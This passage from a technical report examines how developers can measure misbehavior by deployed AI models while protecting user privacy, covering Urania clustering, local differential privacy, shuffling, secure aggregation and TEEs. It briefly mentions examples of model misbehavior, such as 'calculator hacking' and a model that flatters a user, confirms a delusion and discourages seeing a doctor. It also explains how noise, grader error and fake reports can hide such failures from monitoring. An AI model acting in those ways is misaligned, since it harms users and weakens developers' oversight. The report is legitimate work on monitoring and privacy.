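Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. They compared its output with that of Simple-Clio, their simplified, non-private version of Clio. Topic coverage is the share of Simple-Clio's topics that also appear in Urania's summaries. The total ε below includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

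| Total ε | Topic coverage | Comparisons in which a model preferred Urania's summary |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.907 | not tested |
| 17 | 0.723 | 62% |
| 14 | 0.461 | 65% |
| 8 | 0.271 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.078 | 64% |

With other keyword lists, the preference for Urania reached 70%. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at ε = 17 to 300 at ε = 5. As the noise grows, the clustering finds fewer usable centers and places many of them far from any conversations. Even the strictest setting gives weak privacy protection by the usual standard of ε up to 1.

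Coverage can fall sharply without the judges noticing because coverage counts every topic equally, while judges see common topics more often than rare ones. Suppose 300 common topics make up 95% of conversations and 3,400 rare topics make up the other 5%. A tool that loses every rare topic keeps only 8% of the topics, but a judge who receives a random conversation will get one on a surviving topic 95% of the time. The judges also compared only two summaries at a time. When a model scored each summary on its own from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4, so the summary that won a comparison was often still poor.

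The judges may also have favored vague titles. For a conversation where a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Simple-Clio's title was "Russian Language Support and Communication" and Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suggest that "Russian" may have been missing from the keyword list, and that people might be better than models at noticing such lost detail.

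*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in an outside comparison. A model answered broad questions about 10,000 synthetic conversations using only Urania's output at ε = 1. About 65% of the statements in its answers were correct, but the answers covered only 18% of the findings in the reference answers. The test favored tools built for preset questions, and Urania is not one of them. The collection of 10,000 conversations was also small for private clustering.

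The missing topics are the main concern for safety work, because a search for unknown misbehavior is useful only if it finds what developers don't already know. Liu and colleagues could not determine which topics had disappeared. When total ε fell from 17 to 14, the number of clusters dropped by 11% but coverage dropped by 36%, so they suspected that the clustering systematically excludes some types of conversation.

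Urania can find surprising things if they are common enough. In Google's study of image requests, Tucker-Ray and colleagues report a cluster called "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores", which no analyst would have predicted. But the study measured what users asked for, not what the model produced, and nobody could check the classifications against the conversations.

To find misbehavior, a developer would need to give the first model different instructions. Urania groups conversations by subject, so it would scatter cases of calculator hacking among homework, recipes and tax questions. The developer could instead have the model describe only unusual conduct by the assistant, then cluster those descriptions. Liu and colleagues did not test this, although they expect their method to work on other kinds of text.

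### What the attack test and the guarantee leave open

Liu and colleagues also compared how much Urania and Simple-Clio leak. They created 99 ordinary conversations and one sensitive conversation about health, then ran each system 200 times, including the sensitive conversation in half of the runs. A simple attacker guessed that the sensitive conversation was present if any published summary was close to it in meaning. The attacker's AUROC was 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against Simple-Clio, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

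The test is too small to support Knop and Liu's claim that this result is evidence of significantly stronger protection. With 100 runs of each kind, an AUROC typically varies by about 0.04 by chance alone, so the difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The attack was also weak because it did not involve planting conversations, which Annamalai and colleagues later did against Clio. Urania's proof is a better reason to trust it, but at the ε = 21 used in this test, even the proof guarantees very little.

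The proof covers a single conversation, not all of a user's conversations. Razeghi (2026) points out in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* that a user with many conversations can affect the clustering and the counts in several clusters. This matters especially for discovery because Urania, unlike Clio, sets no minimum number of accounts. One person who returns to the same unusual subject hundreds of times could therefore create a published cluster alone.

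A developer could fix the problem by including only one random conversation from each user, but behaviors that repeatedly affect a few people would then be harder to find.

Like Clio, Urania leaves the raw conversations on the developer's servers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not address the risks of keeping them there.

### Adding guesses to the list

A developer can avoid the threshold by guessing a behavior in advance, because a guess made without looking at the data reveals nothing about anyone. SHIP combines this approach with discovery. It keeps the categories whose noisy counts pass a threshold, asks a language model which related categories might be missing, and then sorts the conversations whose original categories failed the threshold into the combined list of kept and suggested categories.

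In tests on three datasets, the guesses helped most at ε = 1, where discovery alone misses the most. They helped less as ε grew, and on a set of consumer complaints discovery alone did better at ε = 10. For misbehavior, a model could propose hundreds of candidates, but each candidate uses up privacy budget if one user can count toward several. The model might also not propose a behavior as odd as calculator hacking.

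SHIP did poorly on patterns that depend on order. When Chen and colleagues used it to find sequences of topics within conversations, it recovered short sequences but missed long ones, even at ε = 10. An exact sequence of five topics may be rare even if each topic is common. The same difficulty would affect misbehavior that develops over many turns, such as a model flattering a user, then confirming a delusion, then discouraging the user from seeing a doctor.

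After finding a new behavior, a developer still needs fixed categories to measure its rate, as it would after using Clio. Razeghi's system counts concepts from a fixed list, which makes figures comparable from month to month. It also caps each user's total contribution, so the privacy protection covers all of a user's conversations together. The system cannot discover anything outside the list, so the developer first has to define the new behavior and add it.

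## What can be learned when each device adds its own noise?

When each device adds noise to its own report, a developer can measure common behaviors without receiving any device's true answer. Measuring a rare behavior, however, can take billions of reports. Google, Apple and Microsoft have all collected statistics this way, mostly about popular things such as emoji and homepages. A technique called shuffling recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy, but it requires users to trust someone to separate the reports from their senders.

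### Randomized response

The idea is four decades older than differential privacy. Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) proposed it for survey questions that people tend to dodge or answer falsely. In one version, respondents spin a spinner out of the interviewer's sight and answer truthfully or falsely depending on where it lands. A "yes" then reveals little about the person who gave it, but an interviewer who knows how often the spinner lands on "true" can still estimate the share of the whole group whose true answer is "yes".

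A phone can do the same. Suppose a grader on the device checks whether a reply showed a certain misbehavior. The device then reports the correct answer with probability p and the opposite answer with probability 1 − p. If the true rate is θ, the expected share of "yes" reports is pθ + (1 − p)(1 − θ). If y is the share that the developer actually receives, solving for θ gives the estimate

θ̂ = (y − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

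This is the Rogan–Gladen correction for a grader with sensitivity p and false-positive rate 1 − p. Here the developer knows both error rates exactly because it chose them, so the estimate is correct on average. With n reports, its variance is

θ(1 − θ)/n + p(1 − p) / [(2p − 1)²n].

The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the second comes from the random answers. A device with a case is p/(1 − p) times as likely to answer "yes" as a device without one, so ε = ln(p/(1 − p)). At ε = 1, a device answers correctly 73% of the time.

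### Why rare behaviors disappear

Suppose a million devices each report on one turn at ε = 1, and the misbehavior occurs in 10 of every 100,000 turns. About 100 devices have a true case. If none did, the developer would expect 268,941 "yes" reports. The 100 cases raise that number by only 46, while chance alone moves it by about 443. The estimated rate therefore has an error of about 96 per 100,000, nearly ten times the true rate, so the developer can't detect the misbehavior from these reports.

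Reducing the error to a tenth of the rate takes about 9.2 billion reports, more than one for every person alive. Reducing it to half the rate, which is barely enough to distinguish the rate from zero, still takes about 370 million.

In the central model, the developer adds noise only once, so the amount of noise doesn't depend on the number of reports. In the local model, each device adds noise to its own report. These errors partly cancel, so the error in the total count grows with the square root of the number of reports rather than with the number itself.

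| Reports | Expected cases | Sampling error | Central noise (ε = 1) | Local noise (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 96 |
| 1 million | 100 | 10 | 1.4 | 960 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 100 | 1.4 | 9,600 |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 1,000 | 1.4 | 96,000 |

At this misbehavior rate, local noise is 96 times the sampling error in every row, so no sample is large enough to make the noise unimportant. A million noisy reports contain about as much information about the rate as 109 exact ones.

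Misbehavior is just as hard to measure in small groups. If 1,000 devices use a language, local noise is about 30 cases. A model that misbehaved in 3% of replies in that language would also produce about 30 cases, which the developer could not reliably tell from noise.

Tracking more behaviors increases the error. If each device reports on 20 behaviors and splits ε = 1 evenly among them, the error for each behavior rises from 96 to 2,000 per 100,000. Having each device report on one randomly chosen behavior, with the full ε, works better. Each behavior then gets only 50,000 reports, but the error is about 430 per 100,000.

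A larger ε restores accuracy quickly, which helps explain why companies choose large values.

| ε | Chance of a false answer | Error with 1 million reports (per 100,000) | Reports needed for an error of 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 1,000 | 1 trillion |
| 1 | 27% | 96 | 9.2 billion |
| 2 | 12% | 43 | 1.8 billion |
| 4 | 1.8% | 14 | 190 million |
| 8 | 0.03% | 2.1 | 4.4 million |

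#### Reporting on a week instead of a turn

A developer can also raise the measured rate by counting affected users instead of turns. Each device could check all its turns for the week and send one noisy answer about whether the misbehavior occurred at all. For users with 50 turns a week, as in the earlier example, the same misbehavior can affect about 500 of every 100,000 users. With a million reports, the error is still 96 per 100,000, but the rate is now about five times the error, which is enough to detect the misbehavior.

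This works only if the cases are spread over many users. If one user in 10,000 has all of them, the behavior becomes undetectable again. The grader's mistakes also add up over many turns. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per turn, about 5% of devices would have at least one false flag each week, ten times as many as have a real case.

#### Noise in exchange for fuller coverage

Adding noise to answers can make a survey more accurate if it leads more people to answer honestly. Warner gives the example of 1,000 people, 60% of whom belong to group A. If a tenth of the others falsely claim to belong, a direct survey overstates the share by 4 percentage points. Using a spinner that points to "true" 80% of the time lowers the mean squared error by 63%, if everyone follows it.

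The same could apply to users who keep their conversations out of a developer's measurements. In the earlier example, a developer saw 60% of traffic and measured 10 cases per 100,000 turns when the true rate was 18. If every user agreed to send noisy reports at ε = 1, the developer would need about 144 million reports to bring the noise below that error of 8 per 100,000. Only the largest services could collect that many, and some users would probably still refuse.

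### Google's RAPPOR

Google used randomized response in its Chrome browser to look for malicious software that changes people's homepages. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes the system, which has to handle web addresses as well as yes-or-no answers. It converts each address into a row of 128 bits by setting up to two of them to 1, in positions that depend on the address, and the rest to 0. The device randomizes every bit before sending the row. Google then estimates how many devices originally had each bit set to 1, and finds which addresses from a list of candidates best explain the totals.

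Daily reports create a further problem because fresh noise averages out. Suppose a device answers the same question 100 times, with a 75% chance of answering correctly each time. If 75 of its answers are "yes", the chance that the truth is "no" is about 1 in 10²⁴. RAPPOR therefore randomizes each address once and stores the result permanently. It adds more noise to each report so that the stored result can't be used to track the device. Each report on homepages had an ε of 0.53. By the paper's formula, the total ε for any one homepage stays below about 2.04, however many reports the device sends.

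About 14 million Chrome users who had opted in contributed data each day. The analysis found 31 unexpected homepage domains, but it could detect a domain only if more than about 14,000 users (0.1%) had it as their homepage. It detected fewer than 0.5% of the 8,616 candidate addresses, though these accounted for about 85% of homepages.

In another trial, Erlingsson and colleagues looked for a malicious program called BADAPPLE.COM in 186,792 reports from 10,133 Windows computers. They detected it and estimated that it made up 2.6% of reports. At best, they expected to detect programs that made up at least 1.5% of reports. They also calculated that detecting an item with a frequency of 0.01% (10 per 100,000) takes 10 billion reports at ε = ln 3 (about 1.1).

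RAPPOR's permanent answers suit homepages because people seldom change their homepage. Measuring misbehavior requires a new random answer each week because the conversations are new. If a device reports weekly for a year with a total ε of 1, and the privacy losses simply add up, each report gets an ε of 1/52. With a million devices, the weekly error is then about 5,200 per 100,000, which would hide even a behavior that affected one user in 20.

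### Microsoft's Windows telemetry

Microsoft faced the same problem with telemetry, the usage data that software sends to its maker. Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017), in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately*, point out that local privacy guarantees are usually strong for one round of collection but weaken quickly when collection is repeated. They developed methods for collecting counters, such as how much someone uses an app each day, with guarantees that hold however long collection continues. Their accuracy is comparable to that of older methods used for a single round. Microsoft has used them on millions of devices.

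The methods estimate averages and distributions, which suits app usage because many devices have something to report. A misbehavior counter would be zero on almost every device, so even with the accuracy of a single round, the error would still be far larger than the rate of a rare misbehavior.

### Apple's privacy budget

Apple announced in 2016 that it would use local differential privacy to learn about new words, emoji and other features, but it did not publish its ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) determined it in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* by reverse-engineering the software on Apple's computers. Each item a device sent had an ε of only 1 or 2, but a device could send several items a day, and Apple renewed the privacy budget daily.

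| Data type (macOS 10.12.3) | ε per item | Items per day | Daily ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The actual maximum on Macs was 6 a day because the links feature did not seem to be active yet. On iPhones with iOS 10.1.1 it was 14, because that version allowed only one new word a day. Unused budget carried over to later days. An iPhone user's daily maximums could add up to 5,110 in a year.

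Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, explained to Wired what an ε of 14 means for someone with a one-in-a-million medical condition. A single upload can multiply the odds that the person has the condition by up to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which brings the odds to roughly even. A second upload can make it almost certain.

According to Wired, Apple replied that participation is voluntary and disputed the figures. It objected that the researchers had added the epsilons for different kinds of data, as if someone could combine emoji and health data to learn about one person. Apple said it does not link the data types or build profiles over time, and that it discards IP addresses. Aleksandra Korolova, a co-author of both the audit and RAPPOR, answered that differential privacy is supposed to protect users even if the company behaves as badly as possible, and that Apple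 could change its other safeguards without telling anyone.

Korolova is right about the formal guarantee. The main advantage of the local model is that users do not have to trust the company's server, and Apple's defense relies on that trust. But the figure of 5,110 is a worst case that requires someone to link a year of one person's reports, and Apple's safeguards make that much harder in practice.

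Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, published later, gives an ε of 4 for each contribution about words, emoji or websites, and 2 for the types of health data that people edit. Apple allows one or two contributions a day, depending on the feature. If each feature has its own allowance, someone who makes every allowed contribution can reach a total ε of 38 a day. That is more than the audit found in the released versions it examined, but less than the 43 that Wired reports for a test version of iOS 11. Access Now, a digital rights organization, welcomed Apple's promise not to store identifiers, but noted that the total still has no long-term limit.

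Brogan reports in *Privacy gaps in Apple’s data collection scheme revealed* that researchers at Imperial College London showed how Apple's use of the local model could reveal people's political leanings and preferred emoji skin tone.

### Noisy reports about AI features

In 2025 Apple described how it uses noisy reports to improve Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. One feature, Genmoji, makes an emoji from a written request such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". Apple polls randomly chosen devices to find out whether a particular fragment has appeared in a request. A device may send back the true answer, a different fragment or a report of no match. Only people who have agreed to share device analytics take part.

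Emails are too long for this method. Apple instead has a language model write artificial emails on many topics, converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its content, and sends the lists to some devices. Each device compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and sends back a noisy report of which artificial email is closest. If devices often pick a message about tennis, Apple can create variants about other sports and repeat the process. It then uses the artificial emails picked most often to train or test its models, and the real emails never leave the device.

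Both methods look for common patterns because Apple wants its models to work well on typical requests. Apple sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use a term before it can be discovered, and presents the loss of rare requests as a privacy benefit. The post gives no ε, but a threshold in the hundreds is plausible. At ε = 4, the noise in a yes-or-no count from a million devices has a standard deviation of about 138, so a count would have to reach roughly 400 to stand out clearly.

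A developer could adapt the email method to misbehavior by sending out artificial examples of bad replies and having each device report whether any of its real replies were similar. This would be most useful for models that run on the device, because the developer has no conversations on its server to examine. But the noise would hide the rarest failures, as it hides unusual requests for emoji.

Apple now also asks users for their actual words. Miller (2026), in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*, reports that iOS 27, released on September 14, 2026, shows people who turn on Siri AI a setup screen with the choices "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now". The type of data Apple collects has not changed, but Apple will now also use it to train its main AI models. Tsai (2026), in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*, quotes a report that "review personnel" may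 examine the material. Apple has also kept noisy statistics, since its privacy page still says it may collect aggregated trends from people who share device analytics. Unlike a noisy count, shared text can show what went wrong in a particular conversation.

### Shuffling

Apple's claim that discarding identifiers protects users has some mathematical support. In the shuffle model, devices send their noisy reports to an intermediary, which removes everything that identifies the senders, shuffles the reports and sends them to the developer. The developer learns how many devices answered "yes" but not which ones.

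Maria's answer changes that number by at most 1, and the false answers from other people's devices help hide the change. Together, the devices need only enough noise to protect one total, so each can answer falsely far less often than if it had to protect its answer alone.

With a million reports, each device only needs to give a false answer with a probability of 1 in 20,000. About 50 devices without a case then answer "yes", along with nearly all of the 100 that have one. The developer receives about 150 "yes" reports and subtracts the 50 it expects to be false. The number of false reports varies by about √50, or 7.

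To see why this protects Maria, suppose almost nobody else has a case. The chance of k − 1 false "yes" reports is k/50 times the chance of k. When k is between 19 and 135, this factor is between 1/e and e, as ε = 1 requires. Values of k outside that range are so unlikely that δ is just under 10⁻⁸.

| Method (1 million reports, ε = 1) | Noise in the count | Noise plus sampling error |
|---|---|---|
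| Local noise, no shuffling | 960 | 960 |
| Local noise with shuffling | 7 | 12 |
| Central Laplace noise | 1.4 | 10.1 |

Shuffling thus recovers more than 99% of the accuracy that the local model loses. It also helps small groups, such as the language with 1,000 devices, where a false-answer rate of 5% is enough and the noise falls from 30 cases to about 8. The developer could then detect misbehavior that occurs in 3% of replies.

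Shuffling improves accuracy only by letting each device add less noise. If the devices kept giving false answers 27% of the time, the error would stay at 960, and shuffling would instead strengthen the privacy guarantee to an ε of about 0.004. In his list of real systems, Desfontaines notes that Apple does some shuffling, and that accounting for this would presumably give a stronger guarantee for Apple's published results.

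Greater accuracy leaves users less protected from the intermediary. A report with a 1 in 20,000 chance of being false has a local ε of about 9.9. About two thirds of the "yes" answers would be true, and anyone who saw the reports before shuffling could see who sent them. The developer therefore should not run the intermediary itself, at least not on ordinary servers where its staff could read the incoming reports. Secure aggregation, which reveals only the total, can replace the intermediary.

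The guarantee also depends on other people's devices following the protocol. If an attacker controlled 90% of the million devices and knew what they had reported, only about five false answers would remain to hide Maria's. The δ for ε = 1 would rise from 10⁻⁸ to about 0.02. A developer can reduce this risk by checking that reports come from real devices, but must do so without learning which device sent which report.

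## Can conversations be counted without the developer seeing them?

A developer can count misbehavior in conversations that its staff cannot read, almost as accurately as under the central model of differential privacy. Cryptography can reveal the sum of many reports without revealing any single one, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) can run a grader on conversations that arrive encrypted. Google uses both methods for features that run on phones. They give much less privacy to users of an ordinary chatbot, because its operator already has the text.

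### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a form of secure aggregation designed for phones. Suppose three phones each hold a 1 if a grader on the phone flagged a reply this week, and a 0 if not. Each pair of phones shares a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its answer and the other subtracts it from its own. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 102 becomes 2 and −22 becomes 78.

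| Phone | True answer | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's | 1 | + 37 + 82 | 20 |
| Ben's | 0 | − 37 + 15 | 78 |
| Chloe's | 1 | − 82 − 15 | 4 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 102, which wraps to 2 |

Maria's phone is equally likely to send any number from 0 to 99 whatever her answer is, so the 20 alone reveals nothing about her answer. The server can work out only that two of the three phones had a flagged reply.

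If Chloe's phone loses its connection, her masks no longer cancel, so the other two numbers add up to 98. To prepare for this, each phone splits its secrets into pieces and gives the pieces to the other phones. If enough phones remain, they can rebuild Chloe's masks for the server, which subtracts 82 and 15 from 98 to get the correct total of 1.

But Chloe's phone may just be slow. If its number arrives after the server has learned her masks, the server can work out her answer. To prevent this, each phone also adds a private mask. The other phones will help the server remove either a phone's shared masks or its private mask, but never both. The protocol still works if up to a third of the phones drop out.

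The main drawback is that phones have to stay online for several rounds of messages. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 10 phones become available per second. Gathering 10,000 phones then takes over 15 minutes, by which time some of the earliest may have gone offline. Rebuilding the masks of missing phones is also a major bottleneck when there are many users, according to *LightSecAgg* (2021).

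### Splitting each report between two servers

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) avoids these rounds by using at least two servers run by different organizations. Each phone splits its answer into random shares that add up to the answer, and sends one share to each server. With two servers and arithmetic that wraps around at 101, Maria's phone could split her 1 into 64 and 38. Each server adds up the shares it receives and publishes only its total. The two totals together give the number of flagged phones. Either server alone sees only random numbers, so Maria's answer stays private as long as at least one server is honest.

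Because each answer is split between the servers, a phone could cheat by submitting 1,000 instead of 1, and neither server would notice. Prio therefore requires the phone to prove that its answer is valid. For a yes-or-no answer x, the rule could be x(x − 1) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1. The servers can't check this directly, since neither knows x.

Instead, the phone evaluates the rule. It encodes the inputs of every multiplication in two polynomials, f and g, and the results in a third, h = f · g. It sends the servers shares of the information that defines these polynomials, and the servers jointly test whether f · g equals h at a random point that the phone could not predict. If h were wrong, the two sides would match at only a few points, so the test would almost certainly fail. The servers exchange only a few hundred bytes per report and learn only whether the answer is valid.

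The method is fast enough to count misbehavior. In a test with 434 yes-or-no questions, far more than the 20 behaviors OpenAI tracks, a phone took 26 milliseconds to prepare its report, and five servers took under 2 milliseconds on average to process it.

Prio can't detect a false answer that has the right form, such as a 0 from a phone that should have reported 1. A dishonest server can also corrupt the total, because the protocol guarantees a correct result only if all servers are honest.

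Prio adds no noise by default, but the servers can add it to their totals. If each server adds Laplace noise at ε = 1, one honest server is enough to protect Maria, and the combined noise has a standard deviation of 2. With a million phones, the local model would need noise with a standard deviation of 960 for the same ε. The drawback is that the developer has to find an independent partner with enough computing power to process every report.

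### Google's one-message protocol

In May 2026 Google announced a system that needs only one message from each phone and no second company. Gascón and Raykova (2026) say in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that Google had already used two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but that the need to keep phones online had limited its use. They don't name the new protocol, but their description resembles Willow, which they both helped develop.

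In Willow, each phone encrypts its answer with its own key. The server can add up the encrypted answers without decrypting them, and only the sum of all the keys can decrypt the total. A small committee, which can consist of other phones, helps the server recover that combined key. In Google's system, the committee helps the server see the total only with noise already added.

Users must trust that most of the committee will not conspire with the server. Bell-Clark and colleagues used a committee of 100 in their experiments. They also describe a version in which a committee checks that a dishonest server has counted each phone at most once. The work of checking grows with the number of phones, a problem that *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) solves. Its committee can check a total from 8 million phones in under a second. *WillowFold* also identifies and closes a gap in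 Willow's security proof.

#### Checking Android's safety classifiers

Google plans to use the new system for Android System SafetyCore, a service that supports safety features on phones, such as protection from unwanted content. SafetyCore's classifiers run on the phone, so Google does not see what they examine. According to Gascón and Raykova, SafetyCore will report metadata about how well its tools work, and engineers will be able to measure the classifiers' "true positive" rate without seeing the content that triggered an alert.

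They do not say which metadata the phones will report, and this matters because a phone can't check whether its own alert was correct. It could report that the user dismissed a warning, but people also dismiss correct warnings, and content that the classifier missed would produce no warning at all. Secure aggregation can add up the phones' classifications without making them more accurate.

A chatbot developer would face the same problem. The protocol computes sums, so a separate grader has to decide whether the model misbehaved in a reply. A phone can run only a small grader, and a large one has to run on a server, where it needs access to the conversation.

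### How a TEE proves what it is running

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets a program on a server read a conversation that the people who run the server can't see. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains the version that Google uses for its Recorder app. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that the machine's operating software never has, so a cloud company's administrator who copies the memory gets only unreadable data.

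The user's phone also needs to verify that the right program is inside, a process called attestation. When the program starts, a separate security processor on the chip computes a fingerprint of it and signs a report containing the fingerprint. The signing key comes from secrets that AMD built into the chip. The phone, or a service acting for it, checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.

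A fingerprint identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. A grader that secretly emails every conversation to the developer's staff would still produce a valid attestation. Someone therefore has to inspect the source code, build the program from it and confirm that its fingerprint matches the attested one.

This last step usually fails. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (*They don't care about this*, 2026) tried to match 115 TEE deployments to their source code. For 88 of them, the developers had not published the code, or had not published a fingerprint or finished program to compare with it. The team matched only 10 of the other 27, and needed private help from the developers for three of those 10. Many causes of failure were mundane, such as a build tool that writes the current time into the program. Google says that outsiders can rebuild the privacy-relevant programs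 in its Recorder system exactly.

### The Recorder system

Recorder is an app for Google's Pixel phones that transcribes and summarizes recordings. Google wanted to know what people use it for without reading their transcripts. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system that analyzes some of the transcripts of users who have turned on the setting "Improve for everyone". The system belongs to the same family of tools as Google's newer word-discovery system for Gboard.

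Suppose Maria records a reminder to call her insurance company. Her phone obtains an encryption key from a key service that runs in a TEE. The phone checks the service's attestation and confirms that the service's code appears in a public log that Google cannot secretly change. It then encrypts the transcript and attaches an access policy that states which programs may process the transcript, how many times they may use it, and the required ε and δ. The policy must also be in the public log, so Google cannot show Maria a strict policy and apply a looser one to her data.

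Google then stores the encrypted transcript on its ordinary servers. When an analysis program requests the decryption key, the key service checks that the program is running in a TEE and is on Maria's list. Inside that TEE, Gemma 3 4B, a small open language model with about 4 billion parameters, assigns the transcript a topic such as "reminder". The software resets the model after each upload so that nothing carries over to the next one.

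Another program limits what each upload can contribute, counts the topics and adds noise. When the topics aren't known in advance, it also withholds those with too few cases. Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* gives the example of a "reminder" category that the system releases and an "alien encounter" category that it withholds. Google's analysts receive only the noisy histogram.

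Analysts can change the model's instructions without a new access policy. If an analyst asked whether each transcript mentioned Maria's policy number, the true count would be 0 or 1, and the noise would hide the difference. The analyst could still try to repeat the question and average out the noise. To prevent this, the key service records how often programs have used each batch of uploads. According to Cheu and colleagues, an operator who tried to erase this record by restarting the service would also destroy the keys to the data.

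### From topic counts to an error rate

The same system could measure how often an AI feature fails. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest that a language model in the TEE could grade the summaries that Recorder produces on the phone, but the only results they show are counts of topics. In June 2026, Tandon still listed automatic grading among the analyses that faster hardware would make possible.

In one possible design, each phone uploads one transcript together with its summary, and the grader checks whether the summary contains a claim the transcript does not support. The system then publishes noisy counts of "supported" and "unsupported" summaries. Each upload adds 1 to only one count, so Laplace noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.4 on each count. Tandon reports that Google's current system processes up to roughly 100,000 inputs in a batch.

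| True error rate | Cases in 100,000 uploads | Sampling error | With privacy noise | False flags at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 44 | 44 | 98 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 10.1 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 100 |

Privacy noise hardly matters in any row, but grader error makes the estimate of the rarest rate useless. Developers should also specify the two labels in advance, because if the system had to discover them, as it can with topics, the threshold for new categories would probably remove an "unsupported" label with only 10 cases.

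#### One upload or one user?

Google describes the strength of its guarantee in two ways. Lagzdin and Ramage say the published chart has a "user-level ε = 1", and Tandon also uses the term "user-level". But Cheu and colleagues state that the system protects each upload separately, and that protecting a user's whole week requires scheduling the uploads accordingly.

The two descriptions are equivalent if each phone sends only one upload for the analysis. If Maria's phone sends 10 uploads with ε = 1 each, her worst-case total is ε = 10. A developer who uses this design to measure misbehavior should therefore state how many uploads each user's phone can send, and over what period.

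Cheu and colleagues plan to remove the ambiguity by putting an identifier inside the encrypted part of each upload. A program in the TEE could then gather all of Maria's uploads from a week and limit them together, without Google seeing the identifier.

#### Setting limits on unseen data

An analyst who cannot see the data has trouble choosing contribution bounds. Suppose each upload contains a week of grader results for 20 behaviors. The analyst has to limit how many behaviors one upload can count toward and how many flags it can add to each.

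Google's system chooses the limits automatically from a randomly selected part of the uploads, using the noisy 83rd percentile described earlier. The target is a 90% chance that each limit falls between the true 73rd and 93rd percentiles. The system then leaves those uploads out of the final count, so each upload enters only one of the two calculations and the total ε does not increase.

Using some uploads for tuning leaves fewer for estimating the final rate. If tuning used a tenth of the uploads, the sampling error of that rate would rise by about 5%. When each upload contains a single yes-or-no grade, the limit is 1 and the developer can skip tuning.

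### Fake phones

A dishonest operator can surround a real user with fake ones. If 9,999 of 10,000 phones are fakes that report zero and the last is Maria's, the exact total is her answer, even if the cryptography works perfectly. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's system, which is designed to withstand this attack. The program in the TEE must add enough noise to hide Maria's answer even if every other user is fake, and her phone can verify this requirement before it uploads anything.

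A minimum group size would not protect her, because the fakes would fill the group. Cheu and colleagues plan to offer such minimums, but only where users are willing to trust the operator.

Noise protects Maria's privacy from fake phones, but they can still distort the result. Someone who wants a model to look dangerous could submit thousands of invented bad replies, and nobody could read them to spot the fakes. Checking that uploads come from genuine phones running genuine software would help, but a real user could still deliberately provoke a model into misbehaving.

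### Attacks on the hardware

TEEs hide what is in memory, but the machine's operator can still observe how a program behaves. If a grader writes a long explanation whenever it flags a conversation, the operator could identify the flagged uploads by how long they take to process, without decrypting anything. Leaks of this kind are called side channels. A grader that always took the same time would prevent this leak, but others come from the size of messages and the order in which a program reads memory.

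Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet prevent such leaks. Albert Cheu also worked on two studies of the problem. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) examined privacy applications on AMD's technology, and *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined Intel's equivalent. Intel replied in a security announcement, also called *TDXRay* (2026), that developers can prevent the attack by following its programming advice. But the SNPeek team says that existing defenses either work only in particular cases or are too slow for practical use. Slow defenses are an especially serious problem for language models, which already strain the processors in Google's system.

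Other attacks break the protection itself. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that a malicious operator could read and change the memory of programs protected by AMD's technology and forge attestation reports. The attack uses only software and succeeded every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. Forged attestation is particularly dangerous for a system like Recorder's, because an attacker could impersonate the key service and phones would then encrypt their transcripts with a key the attacker holds.

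SecurityWeek describes another attack, TEE.fail, which instead captures data with a device placed between the processor and its memory. It works on recent Intel and AMD systems and also undermines attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors. Chip makers generally exclude such physical attacks from their guarantees. Asad and colleagues point out that users must therefore trust whoever has physical control of the machine. In a cloud service, that is typically the company whose software the TEE is supposed to guard against.

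TEEs are still useful despite these attacks, because they stop a curious employee with the right access from simply opening a log file. Reading the conversations would instead take a deliberate attack, which requires skill and is hard to pass off as routine work. But the guarantee is weaker than a mathematical one, and users can't tell whether somebody has already broken it.

Google's newer system uses cryptography as a backup, so individual reports stay encrypted even if the TEE fails. This works for sums but not for Recorder's transcripts, because Gemma has to read each transcript before anything can be summed. A developer can combine the TEE with this cryptography only if the grader runs on the phone.

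#### The chip maker

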